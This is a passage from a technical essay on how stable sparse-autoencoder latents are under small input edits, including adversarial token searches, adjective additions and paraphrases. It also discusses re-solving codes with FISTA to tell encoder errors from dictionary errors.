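Li and colleagues carried out the input half of this design on a large scale. Their search adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method for finding prompts that make language models produce harmful output. In each round, the search uses gradients to shortlist 300 replacement tokens, tries a batch of 100 or 200 candidates, measures the actual effect of each on the code, and keeps the best. After 10 to 30 rounds, it returns a text that differs from the original in one token. For a text of $n$ tokens, they ran one attack at each position and one that added a token at the end. They report averages over all $n+1$ attacks, so the most vulnerable position in a text may do worse than the average.

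Li and colleagues attacked two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, two for Gemma 2 9B and one for Llama 3 8B. The SAEs have between about 16,000 and 131,000 latents, and the Gemma ones use JumpReLU while the Llama one uses TopK. The texts came from four datasets that pair harmful instructions with harmless prompts, business headlines with sports headlines, positive reviews with negative ones, and sentences about the arts with sentences about science. For each dataset and SAE, they selected 200 pairs whose codes overlapped by less than 30% (35% for Gemma 2 2B). They added "The previous sentence is about" to each text and read the activation at the end, where the model should have gathered the meaning of the whole sentence.

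Some attacks targeted the whole code. One version reduced the overlap to 20–30%, as mentioned earlier. Another tried to make the code resemble that of the unrelated text in the pair, and nearly doubled the overlap between the two. In one example, replacing "commit" with "Ethereum" in a request for a tutorial on insider trading raised the overlap with a question about analog watches from 28.7% to 57.9%.

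Other attacks each targeted a single latent, with five latents chosen per text. They flipped over 60% of the chosen latents, and about 90% when the goal was to switch a latent off. They consistently failed only at switching on the latents with the lowest values for the original text. Li and colleagues suspect that many of these latents are dead, meaning that no input activates them.

They also tested unoptimized edits, using GPT-4.1-mini to generate 50 versions of each text with one word replaced by a synonym. Average overlap with the original code ranged from 66% to 73% across the five SAEs, but none of the chosen latents flipped.

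The zero is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because the latents to be switched off were the strongest in the original code and those to be switched on were the weakest. The strongest latents have the widest margins, and the weakest probably include many dead ones, so a mild edit should rarely flip either group. Huang and colleagues found the same contrast under paraphrase, where the latents farthest from the cutoff almost never dropped out. The synonym results are consistent with a code whose strongest latents are stable while many weaker ones switch on and off.

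#### Did the activations move?

The abstract of the EACL 2026 version of Li and colleagues' paper states that the attacks work "without notably affecting the base LLM's activations". The paper does not report the distance between $h$ and $h'$. Its evidence is the probe experiment described earlier and a manual review of the model's summaries of the perturbed texts, which rarely mentioned the inserted token.

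A linear probe computes $w^\top h + b$ and compares the result with zero. When the activation $h$ shifts by $\delta$, the probe's output changes by $w^\top\delta$, so a shift perpendicular to $w$ has no effect on it. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the activation can move in 4,095 of them without changing the output. The miss rate counts only wrong answers, so movement along $w$ affects it only if the probe's classification changes.

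A probe can still give the right answer when narrower content in the text has changed. One attack turned the headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" into "Office UITableView Sees Profit Below Views", and the overlap fell to 23.8%. The headline is still about business, so a business probe should still classify it correctly. But the attack replaced part of the retailer's name with the name of a component for programming iPhone apps, so latents for shops or company names should switch off and latents for software should switch on. At least some of the flips that Li and colleagues count against the SAE probably reflect genuine changes in content.

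Other examples are harder to explain by a change in the model. Li and colleagues also attacked latents with clear published descriptions, using texts that activate them strongly. One latent in Gemma 2 9B responds to verbs such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". In a sentence about a man who was stabbed several times and then hurled a radio, replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" switched the latent off at "hurled", although the verb and its immediate context had not changed. It is hard to see why the model would stop representing the verb's meaning there, though the odd word may have disrupted how it processed the sentence.

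The flips suggest that the activations moved. For the Gemma SAEs, a displacement must have length at least $r_j$ to flip latent $j$, and anyone with the SAE's weights and the original activations can compute this bound. For example, if a latent with value 20, a threshold of 2 and an encoder row of length one switches off, the activation must have moved by at least 18 against that row. Whether 18 is large depends on the typical distance between activations in that layer. The attacks switched off about 90% of latents chosen for being strongly active, so the bounds are unlikely to be trivial.

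The search also limited only the number of tokens changed, not the size of the displacement. To shortlist tokens for attacks on the whole code, it used the cosine similarity between the two vectors of pre-activations. This measure has no thresholds, and the pre-activations are a linear function of $h$ plus a constant, so the gradients favor tokens that move the activation in directions that change the pre-activations. In an appendix, Li and colleagues suggest that small edits can cause disproportionate changes in activations, which might explain why attacks on the whole code disrupt it more in deeper layers. That explanation fits poorly with the claim in their abstract.

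Attacks designed for one model also kept some of their effect on others. A token that exploits a quirk of one encoder should lose its effect on a different model with a different SAE, whereas a token that changes what the text is about should affect both. The transfer suggests real changes in the activations, but SAEs of similar design may share weaknesses that would also let attacks transfer.

Li and colleagues have released their code and data, so running the rest of the design would take fairly little work. The most useful comparison is between displacements from their attacks and displacements of the same length from unrelated pairs. If the two cause similar numbers of flips, the attacks work mainly by moving the activation. If the attacks cause far more, they exploit the SAE. A better probe would target the flipped latent's content, for instance retail companies instead of business in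 general. People or a language model should label its training texts, since labels taken from the latent would repeat the SAE's mistakes.

### Adding an adjective

The adjective test by Bolik and colleagues has a clearer expected result, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel and should keep the noun's latents. They ran it on 200 chains of increasingly specific phrases. If $S_0$ is the set of latents active on the bare noun and $S_k$ the set active on the same noun after $k$ adjectives, the lost-latent rate is

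$$R_k = \frac{|S_0 \setminus S_k|}{|S_0|},$$

the share of the original latents that are no longer active. Bolik and colleagues computed it for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and for GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

The rate is typically 20% to 60% and varies with layer depth and the number of adjectives. With one adjective, it rises with depth and levels off at around 50% in deep layers. Going from one adjective to five adds roughly 20 percentage points. When Bolik and colleagues compared each phrase with the one before it, the first adjective usually caused the largest loss. They suggest that the model shifts from representing an isolated noun to representing a described one, and that later adjectives fit more easily into the second representation.

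A simpler possibility is that some latents switch off because the adjective changes the noun's position and the word before it. In "This is a shovel", the noun follows "a", while in "This is a yellow shovel" it comes one word later and follows "yellow". Latents that track either property should change, whatever the adjective means. One test is to use a displacement from an unrelated pair, such as the one at "car" between "This is a car" and "This is a yellow car", and add it to the activation for "shovel". If this switches off about as many latents as the real edit does, the loss of latents has little to do with the word "shovel" in particular.

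#### Where the lost latents went

Bolik and colleagues ran the same SAE on earlier layers and found that the share of lost latents that had been active upstream varied by model. In the Gemma models and GPT-2, the share was low in early layers and typically peaked at 50% to 80% in the middle of the network. It was around 40% throughout Llama 3.1 8B and around 80% in Mistral 7B, for which SAEs exist at only a few layers.

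The SAE was trained on one layer, so it may misread the others. A latent also has more chances to be active by accident when there are more earlier layers to search. Bolik and colleagues point out that this makes the fall in the share after the middle layers more notable, because chance alone would push it upward. Applying the same test to randomly chosen latents would show how much of the share is accidental.

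Bolik and colleagues then classified the pre-activations of the lost latents. For JumpReLU SAEs, they called a pre-activation near zero if it lay between $-\theta_j$ and $\theta_j$, where $\theta_j$ is the latent's threshold, and negative if it was lower. For other SAEs, they used 0.1 in place of $\theta_j$. In the main model, Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active upstream were near zero at the noun, and few were negative. They conclude that these latents were removed rather than suppressed by an opposing component.

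This result is evidence against strong negative interference in the Gemma models, but it doesn't show that the latents narrowly missed their thresholds. The near-zero range runs from just under the threshold, where a small encoder error could determine whether the latent activates, down to well below zero, where the encoder detects no sign of the feature. The result also doesn't show how strong the latent was before the edit. A latent that falls from 1.1 to 0.9 times its threshold is a marginal case, but it counts as near zero just like one that falls from ten times its threshold to zero and has lost nearly all its evidence. Recording the margin before and after the edit would distinguish these cases.

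Mistral 7B and GPT-2 differ from this pattern. Almost all of these latents were negative in Mistral 7B, and neither group was large in GPT-2. The GPT-2 SAEs use TopK, which probably explains most of the remainder, because a latent can have a pre-activation well above 0.1 and still be inactive if enough others outrank it.

#### Simulating interference

Bolik and colleagues also perturbed activations directly, to see whether interference between latents could produce losses of the observed size. They drew up to 2,000 random decoder directions $f_i$, gave each a random coefficient $\alpha_i$, and added the sum to the noun's activation after rescaling it:

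$$\tilde h = h + \|h\|\,\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i f_i}{\big\|\sum_i \alpha_i f_i\big\|}.$$

They repeated this 50 times per example with coefficients between 0 and 10, between $-5$ and 5, and between $-10$ and 0. In the Gemma models, only the positive coefficients caused substantial losses. In some layers these losses were as large as those from real adjectives. However, they were concentrated in the early and middle layers, whereas losses from real adjectives increase with depth. In the other three models, all three ranges caused high losses.

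The simulation is weak support for Bolik and colleagues' view that interference alone can't explain the losses, though they may be right. The main problem is the length of the added vector. The simulation rescales it to exactly the length of the activation, whether the sum contains one direction or 2,000. If the vector is perpendicular to $h$, adding it turns the activation by 45 degrees and makes it 41% longer. The paper does not report how far a real adjective moves the activation. If the real displacement is a third as long, the simulation greatly overstates the effect interference can have at the noun.

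The fixed length also undermines the comparison across layers. If adjectives change activations more in deeper layers, relative to the activations' length, interference would cause more flips there. A simulation that uses the same relative length in every layer cannot reproduce that trend, so its failure to do so is not evidence against interference.

The composition of the vectors is a further problem. The SAE in the main results has a target of roughly 60 to 150 active latents, far fewer than the 1,500 directions that the comparison across layers adds at once. With so many positive coefficients, even a slight tendency of decoder directions to point the same way dominates the sum. Suppose the average overlap between two directions is 0.001. For $n = 1{,}500$ coefficients drawn evenly between 0 and 10, the expected squared length of the sum is

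$$n\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2] + n(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha]^2 \times 0.001 \;\approx\; 50{,}000 + 56{,}000 .$$

The second term comes entirely from the shared tendency and already exceeds the first, so every run would push the activation in much the same direction, whichever latents it drew. For coefficients between $-5$ and 5, the average is zero and the second term disappears. The contrast between positive and mixed coefficients in the Gemma models may therefore reflect one shared direction rather than a difference between adding and removing features.

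A matched version would set the vector's length to match the real pair. It would add only the latents that the adjective switched on, at their strengths in the real code, and measure how many of the noun's latents they displace. It could then repeat the test with the same number of latents from other adjectives.

### Traps in counting flips

Latents near their cutoff can make up most of a flip count. In the paraphrase experiment by Huang and colleagues, the dropout rates for eight equal groups of latents, from the thinnest margins to the widest, were 94%, 90%, 83%, 68%, 45%, 20%, 8% and 0.6%. The average is 51%, and only one group's rate is close to it. Two SAEs can have different averages just because one has more latents near the cutoff. In GPT-2, the gap between the last selected latent and the first rejected one was less than 0.01 on 10% of inputs when $k$ was 32, and on 54% when $k$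 was raised to 128.

The matched-displacement design avoids this problem within a single example, because $\delta$ and all its controls start from the same $h$ and therefore have the same margins. Margins can differ between SAEs, layers or datasets, so comparisons across them should report flips by margin.

Training an SAE to have wider margins is not a solution in itself, because it can make the SAE less stable in use. When Huang and colleagues did this, the share of inputs with a narrow gap fell from 54% to 27%, but reconstruction error quadrupled and rare latents survived paraphrase less often.

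Dead latents make an SAE look more robust than it is, because no attack can switch them on. They also inflate the denominator of any flip rate computed over the whole dictionary. In the SAEs that Huang and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 9B, 76% of latents were alive with a dictionary of 16,384, but only 52% with 65,536. Researchers should identify live latents on a separate sample of text and count only those. When trying to switch latents on, they can reasonably target latents known to be active on comparable text, as Li and colleagues did in their attacks aimed at an unrelated text.

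Because TopK forces one latent off when another comes on, it helps to split the latents that switch off into two groups. Let $c$ be the lowest selected pre-activation for the original activation. If a latent's new pre-activation is below $c$, or is zero or less, the latent switched off because its own pre-activation fell. If the new pre-activation is positive and at least $c$, the latent would have stayed on under the old cutoff, and it switched off because enough other latents now have higher pre-activations. A selected latent is also not always active. At large $k$, the lowest-ranked selected latents often have negative pre-activations, which the SAE then sets to zero, so a latent can enter or leave the top $k$ without ever being active.

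Overlap scores also don't count flips. Li and colleagues compare the $k$ strongest latents in two codes, where $k$ is the number active on the unrelated text in the pair. A JumpReLU code has no fixed number of active latents, so a latent can drop out of the $k$ strongest and lower the overlap while staying active.

The result also depends on which token positions are used. Li and colleagues read one activation at the end of the text, and Bolik and colleagues count a latent as active if it is active on any token of the noun. Huang and colleagues encode the average of all tokens' activations, although they train the SAE on single tokens. This average may be unlike any activation the SAE was trained on, so some flips found with averaging may not occur on individual tokens.

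A flip rate also needs a baseline from ordinary text, and *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes one way to get it. Researchers give a language model texts that activate a latent, have it write similar ones, and count how often the latent is active on the new texts. The method needs no written description of the latent, so a poor description can't be mistaken for a poor latent. If a latent is inactive on 40% of the new texts, an edit that switches it off in 45% of cases shows very little.

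Flips within one pair of texts are not independent observations, because a single displacement moves every pre-activation at once. Two hundred pairs with fifty flips each provide at most 200 independent displacements, so confidence intervals should treat the pair of texts as the unit. For claims about a type of SAE, the unit is the trained SAE, so Huang and colleagues compute their error bars across separately trained SAEs.

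## Solving for the code again with the decoder frozen

The flip counts so far all come from the encoder's codes, so they can't show whether a better code with the same dictionary would have avoided the flips. To test this, a researcher can keep the SAE's decoder, discard its encoder, and solve the sparse coding problem again for the original activation $h$ and the perturbed activation $h'$, a method often called inference-time optimization. Flips that disappear from the new codes were encoder errors, while those that remain come from the dictionary, the model, or the sensitivity of the sparse code itself.

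The comparison needs four codes, one from the encoder and one from the solver for each of $h$ and $h'$, because the two codes can differ for either activation. Suppose the encoder switches a latent off between $h$ and $h'$.

| Latent in the re-optimized codes | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| On for both | The encoder missed the latent in $h'$ |
| Off for both | The encoder was wrong about $h$, or the solver covers the same content with another latent |
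| On, then off | The flip remains, so it is not an encoder error |
| Off, then on | The encoder and the solver disagree about both activations |

Checking only the latents that flipped in the encoder's code biases the comparison in the solver's favor, because that sample includes every flip in the encoder's code but omits the latents that flipped only in the solver's. A fair comparison counts flips in both codes over all live latents.

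### The objective and the FISTA updates

Write $x = h - b_{\text{dec}}$ for the activation without the decoder's bias, $D$ for the decoder matrix, and $d_j$ for its columns, each scaled to length one. The problem is the non-negative Lasso from the three-feature plane:

$$\min_{z \ge 0}\; \tfrac12 \|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j .$$

Without the scaling, a latent with a long decoder column could rebuild the same content with a smaller value and so incur a smaller penalty. If the SAE rescales activations before encoding them, the solver must use the rescaled activations.

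FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, starts from $q^{(1)} = z^{(0)} = 0$ and $t_1 = 1$. Each iteration $k$ then has three steps:

$$
\begin{aligned}
g^{(k)} &= q^{(k)} + \eta\, D^\top\big(x - Dq^{(k)}\big) && \text{(gradient step)}\\
z^{(k)} &= \max\big(0,\; g^{(k)} - \eta\lambda\big) && \text{(soft threshold)}\\
q^{(k+1)} &= z^{(k)} + \frac{t_k - 1}{t_{k+1}}\big(z^{(k)} - z^{(k-1)}\big), \quad t_{k+1} = \frac{1+\sqrt{1+4t_k^2}}{2} && \text{(momentum)}
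\end{aligned}
$$

The first two steps are one iteration of the typical sparse coding solver described earlier, and the gradient step also lowers latents that contribute too much to the reconstruction. Momentum then moves the code a little further in the direction it was already moving. Without momentum, the method is ISTA, whose distance from the best objective value shrinks in proportion to $1/k$ after $k$ iterations. *Accelerate the Warm-up Stage in the Lasso Computation via a Homotopic Approach* (2020) explains that momentum improves this rate to $1/k^2$ with almost no extra computation per iteration.

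The step size is $\eta = 1/L$, where $L$ is the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top D$. Repeatedly multiplying a random vector by $D^\top D$ and rescaling it each time gives a good estimate of $L$.

In the plane, $L = 1.72$. In Case A, $h = 1.1\,d_1$ and the encoder wrongly switched on latent 2. FISTA also switches it on in the first iteration, with a value of 0.33. Over the next four iterations the value falls to 0.26, 0.17, 0.08 and 0.01 as latent 1 accounts for more of the activation. In the sixth iteration it reaches zero and stays there.

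Barin-Pacela and colleagues give 100 to 300 iterations as the usual range. In their synthetic tests, 100 were enough for runs started from zero and from the encoder's code to reach the same solution. They used 200 for a dictionary of 16,384 directions on Gemma 2 2B. They suggest computing $D^\top D$ once in advance, but for that dictionary it has 268 million entries. The two multiplications it replaces, by $D$ and $D^\top$, involve only about 75 million. With wide dictionaries, multiplying by $D$ and then $D^\top$ at each iteration takes less computation and far less memory.

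### When to stop

A fixed number of iterations may not be enough for the solver to converge, and the objective value alone doesn't reliably show whether it has. *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) notes that standard FISTA is not a descent algorithm, so the objective can rise temporarily. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives a variant in which the objective never rises, but even then a small improvement doesn't prove the code is close to optimal.

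The duality gap does. *Convex and Network Flow Optimization for Structured Sparsity* (2011) uses it as the stopping rule for FISTA. Let $r = x - Dz$ be the current remainder, and shrink it, if necessary, to a vector $\theta$ whose match $d_j^\top\theta$ with every direction is at most $\lambda$. For the Lasso, the gap is

$$G = \tfrac12\|r\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j - \tfrac12\|x\|^2 + \tfrac12\|x-\theta\|^2 .$$

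The current objective is at most $G$ above the best possible value. The gap also helps in checking flips, because the optimal remainder lies within $\sqrt{2G}$ of $\theta$. If $d_j^\top\theta + \sqrt{2G} < \lambda$, latent $j$ must therefore be zero in the exact code, whatever its current value. It is sensible to run the solver until $\sqrt{2G}$ is about one percent of $\lambda$, then list the few latents that remain undecided.

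### Matching pursuit and hard limits

The Lasso penalizes the total size of the code. A TopK SAE instead limits the number of active latents, which suggests minimizing the reconstruction error with at most $k$ active latents. This version of sparse coding is NP-hard, so practical solvers only approximate the solution.

Matching pursuit is a greedy approximation that, at each step, picks the latent whose direction best matches what remains of the activation, sets its value to the size of the match, and subtracts its contribution. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that it never revises a value or removes a latent it has chosen. Suppose two features overlap by 0.6 and have strengths 1 and 0.5. Matching pursuit gives the first latent $1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 1.3$, which includes part of the second feature, so the second latent gets only 0.32. FISTA adjusts both values together and, with a penalty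 of 0.1, arrives at 0.94 and 0.44, each about 0.06 too low because of the penalty.

For a study of flips, the greater problem with matching pursuit is that its greedy choices can cascade. If two directions match $x$ almost equally well, a tiny perturbation can change which one is chosen first, and every later choice then depends on a different remainder. This can produce flips that neither the encoder nor the dictionary caused. A hard limit on the number of active latents also forces one off whenever another comes on, as TopK does. Matching pursuit is useful as a second check because it can use exactly as many active latents as a TopK encoder, but the Lasso should be the main test because any converged solver gives the same answer.

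### What the amortization gap theorem guarantees

O'Neill and colleagues proved that an SAE encoder with one linear map and one nonlinearity cannot recover every sparse code exactly, even under conditions where a full search can. Their theorem assumes $N$ features, of which at most $K$ are active at once, with $K \ge 2$. Every combination of up to $K$ features can occur. The activation has $M$ dimensions, where $M$ is less than $N$ but at least $K\log(N/K)$. The feature directions also satisfy the restricted isometry property, meaning that distances between sparse codes stay nearly the same when the codes become activations.

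The earlier proof sketch showed that the encoder can recover pairs exactly only if it reads each feature without interference. The remaining step uses rank, the number of linearly independent rows in a matrix. When the encoder is given each feature alone, its $N$ pre-activations for that feature form one row of a matrix. This matrix has rank at most $M$ because each row is computed from an $M$-dimensional activation. Without interference, every off-diagonal entry would be zero and the matrix would have rank $N$, which is impossible because $N$ is larger than $M$.

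The theorem depends on pairs of active features. In the earlier example with directions 120 degrees apart, a ReLU encoder recovers any single feature exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the readings become $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $-1$. The encoder switches on the right latents but gets their strengths wrong, so it fails by the theorem's standard. If feature 2 has strength 0.4 and feature 1 stays at 1, feature 2's reading is $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$, and the encoder misses it.

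The theorem therefore proves that the encoder gets some values wrong, which need not produce a single flip. Whether it also gets the support wrong depends on the strengths and overlaps. Suppose $k$ features are active, with strengths between $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$, and no two directions overlap by more than $\mu$. An encoder that projects onto each direction reads at least $a_{\min} - (k-1)\mu a_{\max}$ for a feature that is present and at most $k\mu a_{\max}$ for one that is absent. One threshold separates the two whenever

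$$a_{\min} > (2k-1)\,\mu\, a_{\max} .$$

With fifty active features of equal strength, this guarantee requires every overlap to be below about 0.01, which is impossible for the 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions considered earlier. But with random signs, the features' interference would usually be small enough for a threshold to filter out easily. Theory doesn't settle the cases in between, so researchers have to measure how many flips come from the gap.

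A newer result from Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) bears more directly on whether a latent should be on. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* considers features that are either present or absent, with random noise added to the activation. If a feature's direction partly overlaps another's, no encoder that passes a single projection of the activation through a fixed function can compute the exact probability that the feature is present, because the evidence for one feature depends on which others already explain the activation. The result covers ReLU, JumpReLU and fixed-threshold BatchTopK encoders, but not TopK, where each latent's state depends on all the other pre-activations. It also concerns exact probabilities, and an encoder that gets a probability wrong can still make the right on-or-off decision.

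### How large the gap was on synthetic data

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features per example. They scored each method by its mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each true feature with one latent, computes the correlation between their values across examples, and averages the absolute correlations. A perfect method scores 1.

In the first experiment, the true codes were known, and encoders were trained to predict them directly. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) with a hidden layer of 1,024 units between the activation and the code scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder. Since neither method had to learn a dictionary, this difference comes from the encoders. The gap was slightly wider in a larger version of the experiment with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions, 20 active features and 500,000 training examples.

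The second experiment used the true dictionary and kept it fixed. The MLP scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE encoder, and a solver that started from the SAE's codes scored highest, at about 0.75. When the methods had to learn both the codes and the dictionary, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the others.

The second experiment is the closest to a re-optimization test, but it probably overstates the encoder's share of the problem. Going by the objectives in their paper, O'Neill and colleagues trained these encoders only to reconstruct the activation, while the solver also had a sparsity penalty. With 16 directions in 8 dimensions, many dense codes reconstruct an activation perfectly, so the encoders' training did less to favor the sparse one. The researchers also drew the features' strengths from a normal distribution, which makes half of them negative. If the encoders ended in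 a ReLU, as in the proof, they could not output negative values, but the solver as written could. The first experiment avoids both problems because the MLP and the SAE encoder had the same objective and the same kind of output.

The 0.1 difference shows that one-pass encoders lose accuracy even on a small problem, but none of these experiments perturbed an activation, so it can't be converted into a flip rate. A method could have a low MCC and few flips if its errors were consistent, or a high MCC and many flips among weak latents.

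In their test on GPT-2, the sparse coding method took 100 gradient steps per batch, and afterwards none of its values was exactly zero. Ignoring values below $10^{-5}$ left about 19 active latents per activation, compared with 36 for the SAE. Without that cutoff, every latent would count as active and there would be no flips to measure. FISTA's soft threshold avoids this by producing exact zeros.

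### When the best code is itself unstable

How easily a small displacement can flip a latent in the exact code depends on the latents' margins and on how much their directions overlap.

For an inactive latent, the margin is $\lambda - d_j^\top r$, the amount by which its match with the remainder falls short of the penalty. The optimal remainder is the closest vector to $x$ whose match with every direction is at most $\lambda$. The vectors that meet this condition form a convex set, and replacing two points with their closest points in a convex set never moves them farther apart. Moving the activation by $\nu$ therefore moves the remainder by at most $\nu$ and changes each match by at most $\nu$, so a latent with a margin above $\nu$ can't switch on.

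*Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* gives a bound for the whole code. It defines the encoder gap $\tau_s$ as the smallest margin left after setting aside the $s$ latents with the thinnest margins, which include the active ones. If $\tau_s > 2\nu$, then for any displacement no longer than $\nu$,

$$\|z(x) - z(x+\delta)\|_2 \le \frac{\nu}{\sqrt{1-\eta_s}} .$$

Here $\eta_s$ measures how much overlaps among any $s$ directions distort lengths. It is zero if the directions are perpendicular and close to one if some of them nearly coincide. The bound means that if all other latents are far from switching on, a small displacement can change the code only slightly. An active latent whose value exceeds the bound can't switch off.

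At $h = d_1$ in the plane, where latent 2's margin is 0.04, the published bound covers displacements up to 0.02, and the simpler argument rules out a flip of latent 2 for displacements up to 0.04. The shortest displacement that switches it on is 0.05. In a real SAE the bound will rarely apply. No margin exceeds $\lambda$, so the bound covers displacements of at most $\lambda/2$. The true value of $\eta_s$ is generally too hard to compute, and the simplest substitute is $s-1$ times the largest overlap. With $s = 50$, this substitute is useless once any two directions overlap by more than about 0.02. The margins are easy to compute, though, and grouping the solver's flips by margin shows how many come from latents that almost any displacement would have flipped.

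#### Near-duplicate directions

Suppose latent 1 is the only active latent, and another direction overlaps with it by $\rho$. The shortest displacement that switches the second latent on is

$$\lambda\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}} .$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the change in the activation needed to shift activity from one latent to the other is 0.05 when their overlap is 0.6, but only 0.007 when it is 0.99. If a dictionary has two latents for almost the same thing, a negligible change in the activation can therefore shift activity between them.

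If the two directions are identical, the code isn't unique, because any split of the value between them gives the same loss. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) proves that the solution is unique when the directions are in general position, which random directions are with probability one. Trained dictionaries probably are too, but a unique solution can still be unstable. *On the Distribution, Model Selection Properties and Uniqueness of the Lasso Estimator* (2017) adds that the reconstruction is always unique, even when the code is not. This suggests grouping latents whose directions nearly coincide and counting a flip only when the whole group switches on or off. If most flips disappear, they were swaps between near-duplicates.

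The code can also change if the dictionary does. *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding* (Mehta and Gray, 2012) introduced the margin that the encoder gap is based on, but used it to study small changes to the dictionary with the activation held fixed. It shows that the support stays identical if every active latent's value and every inactive latent's margin exceed some $\tau$, and the change to the dictionary is small enough compared with $\tau$. At $h = d_1$, this condition allows one direction to rotate by roughly a tenth of a degree, while the plane tolerates a little over three degrees. The guarantee is therefore very conservative, but it still identifies the latents most at risk from dictionary error, which are those with small margins or values.

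*Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) proves a more general "no-free-lunch" theorem, that an algorithm which encourages sparsity cannot be stable. In learning theory, stable means that changing one training example barely affects what the algorithm learns, so the theorem doesn't directly concern flips.

#### Evidence that sparse coding can be more robust

Competition between latents can also protect a code from perturbations. In *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020) studied a network that solves the same non-negative Lasso by letting each latent suppress others in proportion to their overlap. In a one-pass encoder, the activations that give a latent a particular value lie on a flat surface, so a perturbation along that surface can change the activation a lot without changing the latent. In the sparse coding network these surfaces curve,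 so a latent's value drops as the activation moves away from the latent's preferred direction. With the same weights, each latent in a linear encoder responded strongly to more natural images than the corresponding latent in the sparse coding network.

They also trained classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, with and without a sparse coding layer at the start. They then changed each image until the classifier was 90% confident in a wrong label. The classifiers with sparse coding required larger changes on average in all but one comparison. The attacks targeted the sparse coding network itself, so this is a fair test of its robustness. However, the first layer of the ordinary classifiers learned from the labels while the sparse coding layer did not, so the advantage may come partly from different weights. The test also measures the classifier's final answer, which can stay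 the same while many latents flip.

These results are compatible with Luther and Seung's finding that exact codes are sensitive to slight warping. Competition stops a latent from responding to content that other latents explain better, but it can also make latents with similar directions replace one another. Which effect dominates in an SAE depends on its dictionary and on the perturbations.

### Choices that can fake a result

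The easiest way to get a misleading answer is to compare an encoder and a solver that have different numbers of active latents. If 30 of the encoder's 100 active latents switch off, and 6 of the solver's 20 do, the solver has a fifth as many flips but the same flip rate. Even the rates aren't comparable, because a solver with a high penalty keeps only the strongest latents, which tend to have the widest margins.

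The choice of penalty can also change how a single latent's flip is classified. In Case B, the encoder and the solver with $\lambda = 0.1$ both switch latent 1 off. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the solver keeps it on at 0.009, so the flip would count as an encoder error, even though the latent's value was 0.95 before the perturbation and the solver still misses feature 1 almost entirely.

The remedy is to choose $\lambda$ so that the solver and the encoder have the same average number of active latents on unperturbed activations, and keep it fixed for the perturbed ones. Varying $\lambda$ so that the solver's average ranges from about half to double that number shows which verdicts depend on the choice. Barin-Pacela and colleagues needed such a sweep because their solver's penalty was 1,000 times the one used to train the SAEs. Varying the penalty from 0.001 to 2 did not change their conclusion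 that a better solver cannot make up for a bad dictionary.

The same minimum flip size should also apply to both codes. A Lasso latent can switch on at any value above zero, unlike a JumpReLU latent, which must exceed a threshold, so counting every flip makes the solver look less stable than it is. Reporting results for several minimum sizes avoids relying on one arbitrary cutoff.

**Missing constraints** make the solver's problem different from the encoder's. Suppose the activation in the plane moves from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, -0.06)$. A solver that allows negative values gives latent 3 a negative value, because its match with the remainder is $-0.108$, which is larger in size than the penalty. A non-negative solver leaves it off. Forgetting to subtract the decoder's bias is just as harmful, because the solver then uses latents to rebuild a constant that the bias already supplies. These latents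 displace others and change their margins.

**Too few iterations** can create flips that the exact code doesn't have. After five iterations in the plane, latent 2 is off when feature 1 has strength 0.9 and on when it has strength 1, although it is off in the exact code both times. If the solver stops too early, starting from the encoder's codes also tends to preserve the encoder's flips, and starting the perturbed problem from the original solution tends to hide real ones. Besides checking the duality gap, a researcher can compute the Lasso objective for the encoder's code, after adjusting the code's values for the scaling of the columns. If the solver has converged, its solution must have an objective no higher than that.

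#### Searching for perturbations against the solver

A perturbation chosen because it flips the encoder's latents tests the encoder at its worst, but it is close to arbitrary for the solver. The solver will then look more stable even if it is just as vulnerable to other perturbations.

In the plane, this illusion arises even though the encoder and the solver are equally close to switching latent 2 on. At $h = d_1$, both leave it off, and the shortest displacement that switches it on has length 0.05 for each. A displacement of 0.055 along $d_2$ raises the encoder's projection from 0.60 to 0.655, which crosses the threshold of 0.65. The solver keeps the latent off, because latent 1 absorbs part of the displacement and the match with the remainder reaches only 0.095. With a displacement of the same length perpendicular to $d_1$, the encoder's projection reaches only 0.644, so the encoder keeps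 the latent off, while the match with the remainder rises to 0.104 and the solver switches it on. Someone who tested only the first displacement would conclude that the encoder was at fault, and someone who tested only the second would conclude that the solver was.

The search therefore has to run twice, once against each method, with the same limit on the size of the perturbation. For activation-space perturbations, there are simple formulas for the solver. Let $S$ be its active latents and $D_S$ their directions. The shortest displacements that flip latent $j$ have the lengths

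$$\frac{\lambda - d_j^\top r}{\|P d_j\|} \;\;\text{to switch it on}, \qquad \frac{z_j}{\sqrt{\big[(D_S^\top D_S)^{-1}\big]_{jj}}} \;\;\text{to switch it off},$$

where $P$ removes the part of $d_j$ that the active directions can already rebuild. These lengths hold as long as no other latent flips first. They correspond to the encoder's distance $r_j$, so comparing the two for every latent shows where each method is fragile before any search begins.

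Testing edits to text takes more compute, because each candidate requires running the model and solving for the code again. A search like Li and colleagues', with up to 200 candidates in each of 30 rounds, would require solving up to 6,000 problems per token position. A GPU can solve many of these at once, and gradients from the current support can narrow the list of candidates.

Each set of perturbations should then be tested on both methods. If the encoder's latents flip far more under its own worst perturbations than the solver's do under the solver's worst, one-pass encoding adds instability. If the two flip about equally, replacing the encoder would only change which perturbations cause the flips. Ordinary paraphrases are a useful third set because they weren't chosen to make either method fail.

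## Telling a bad encoder from a bad dictionary

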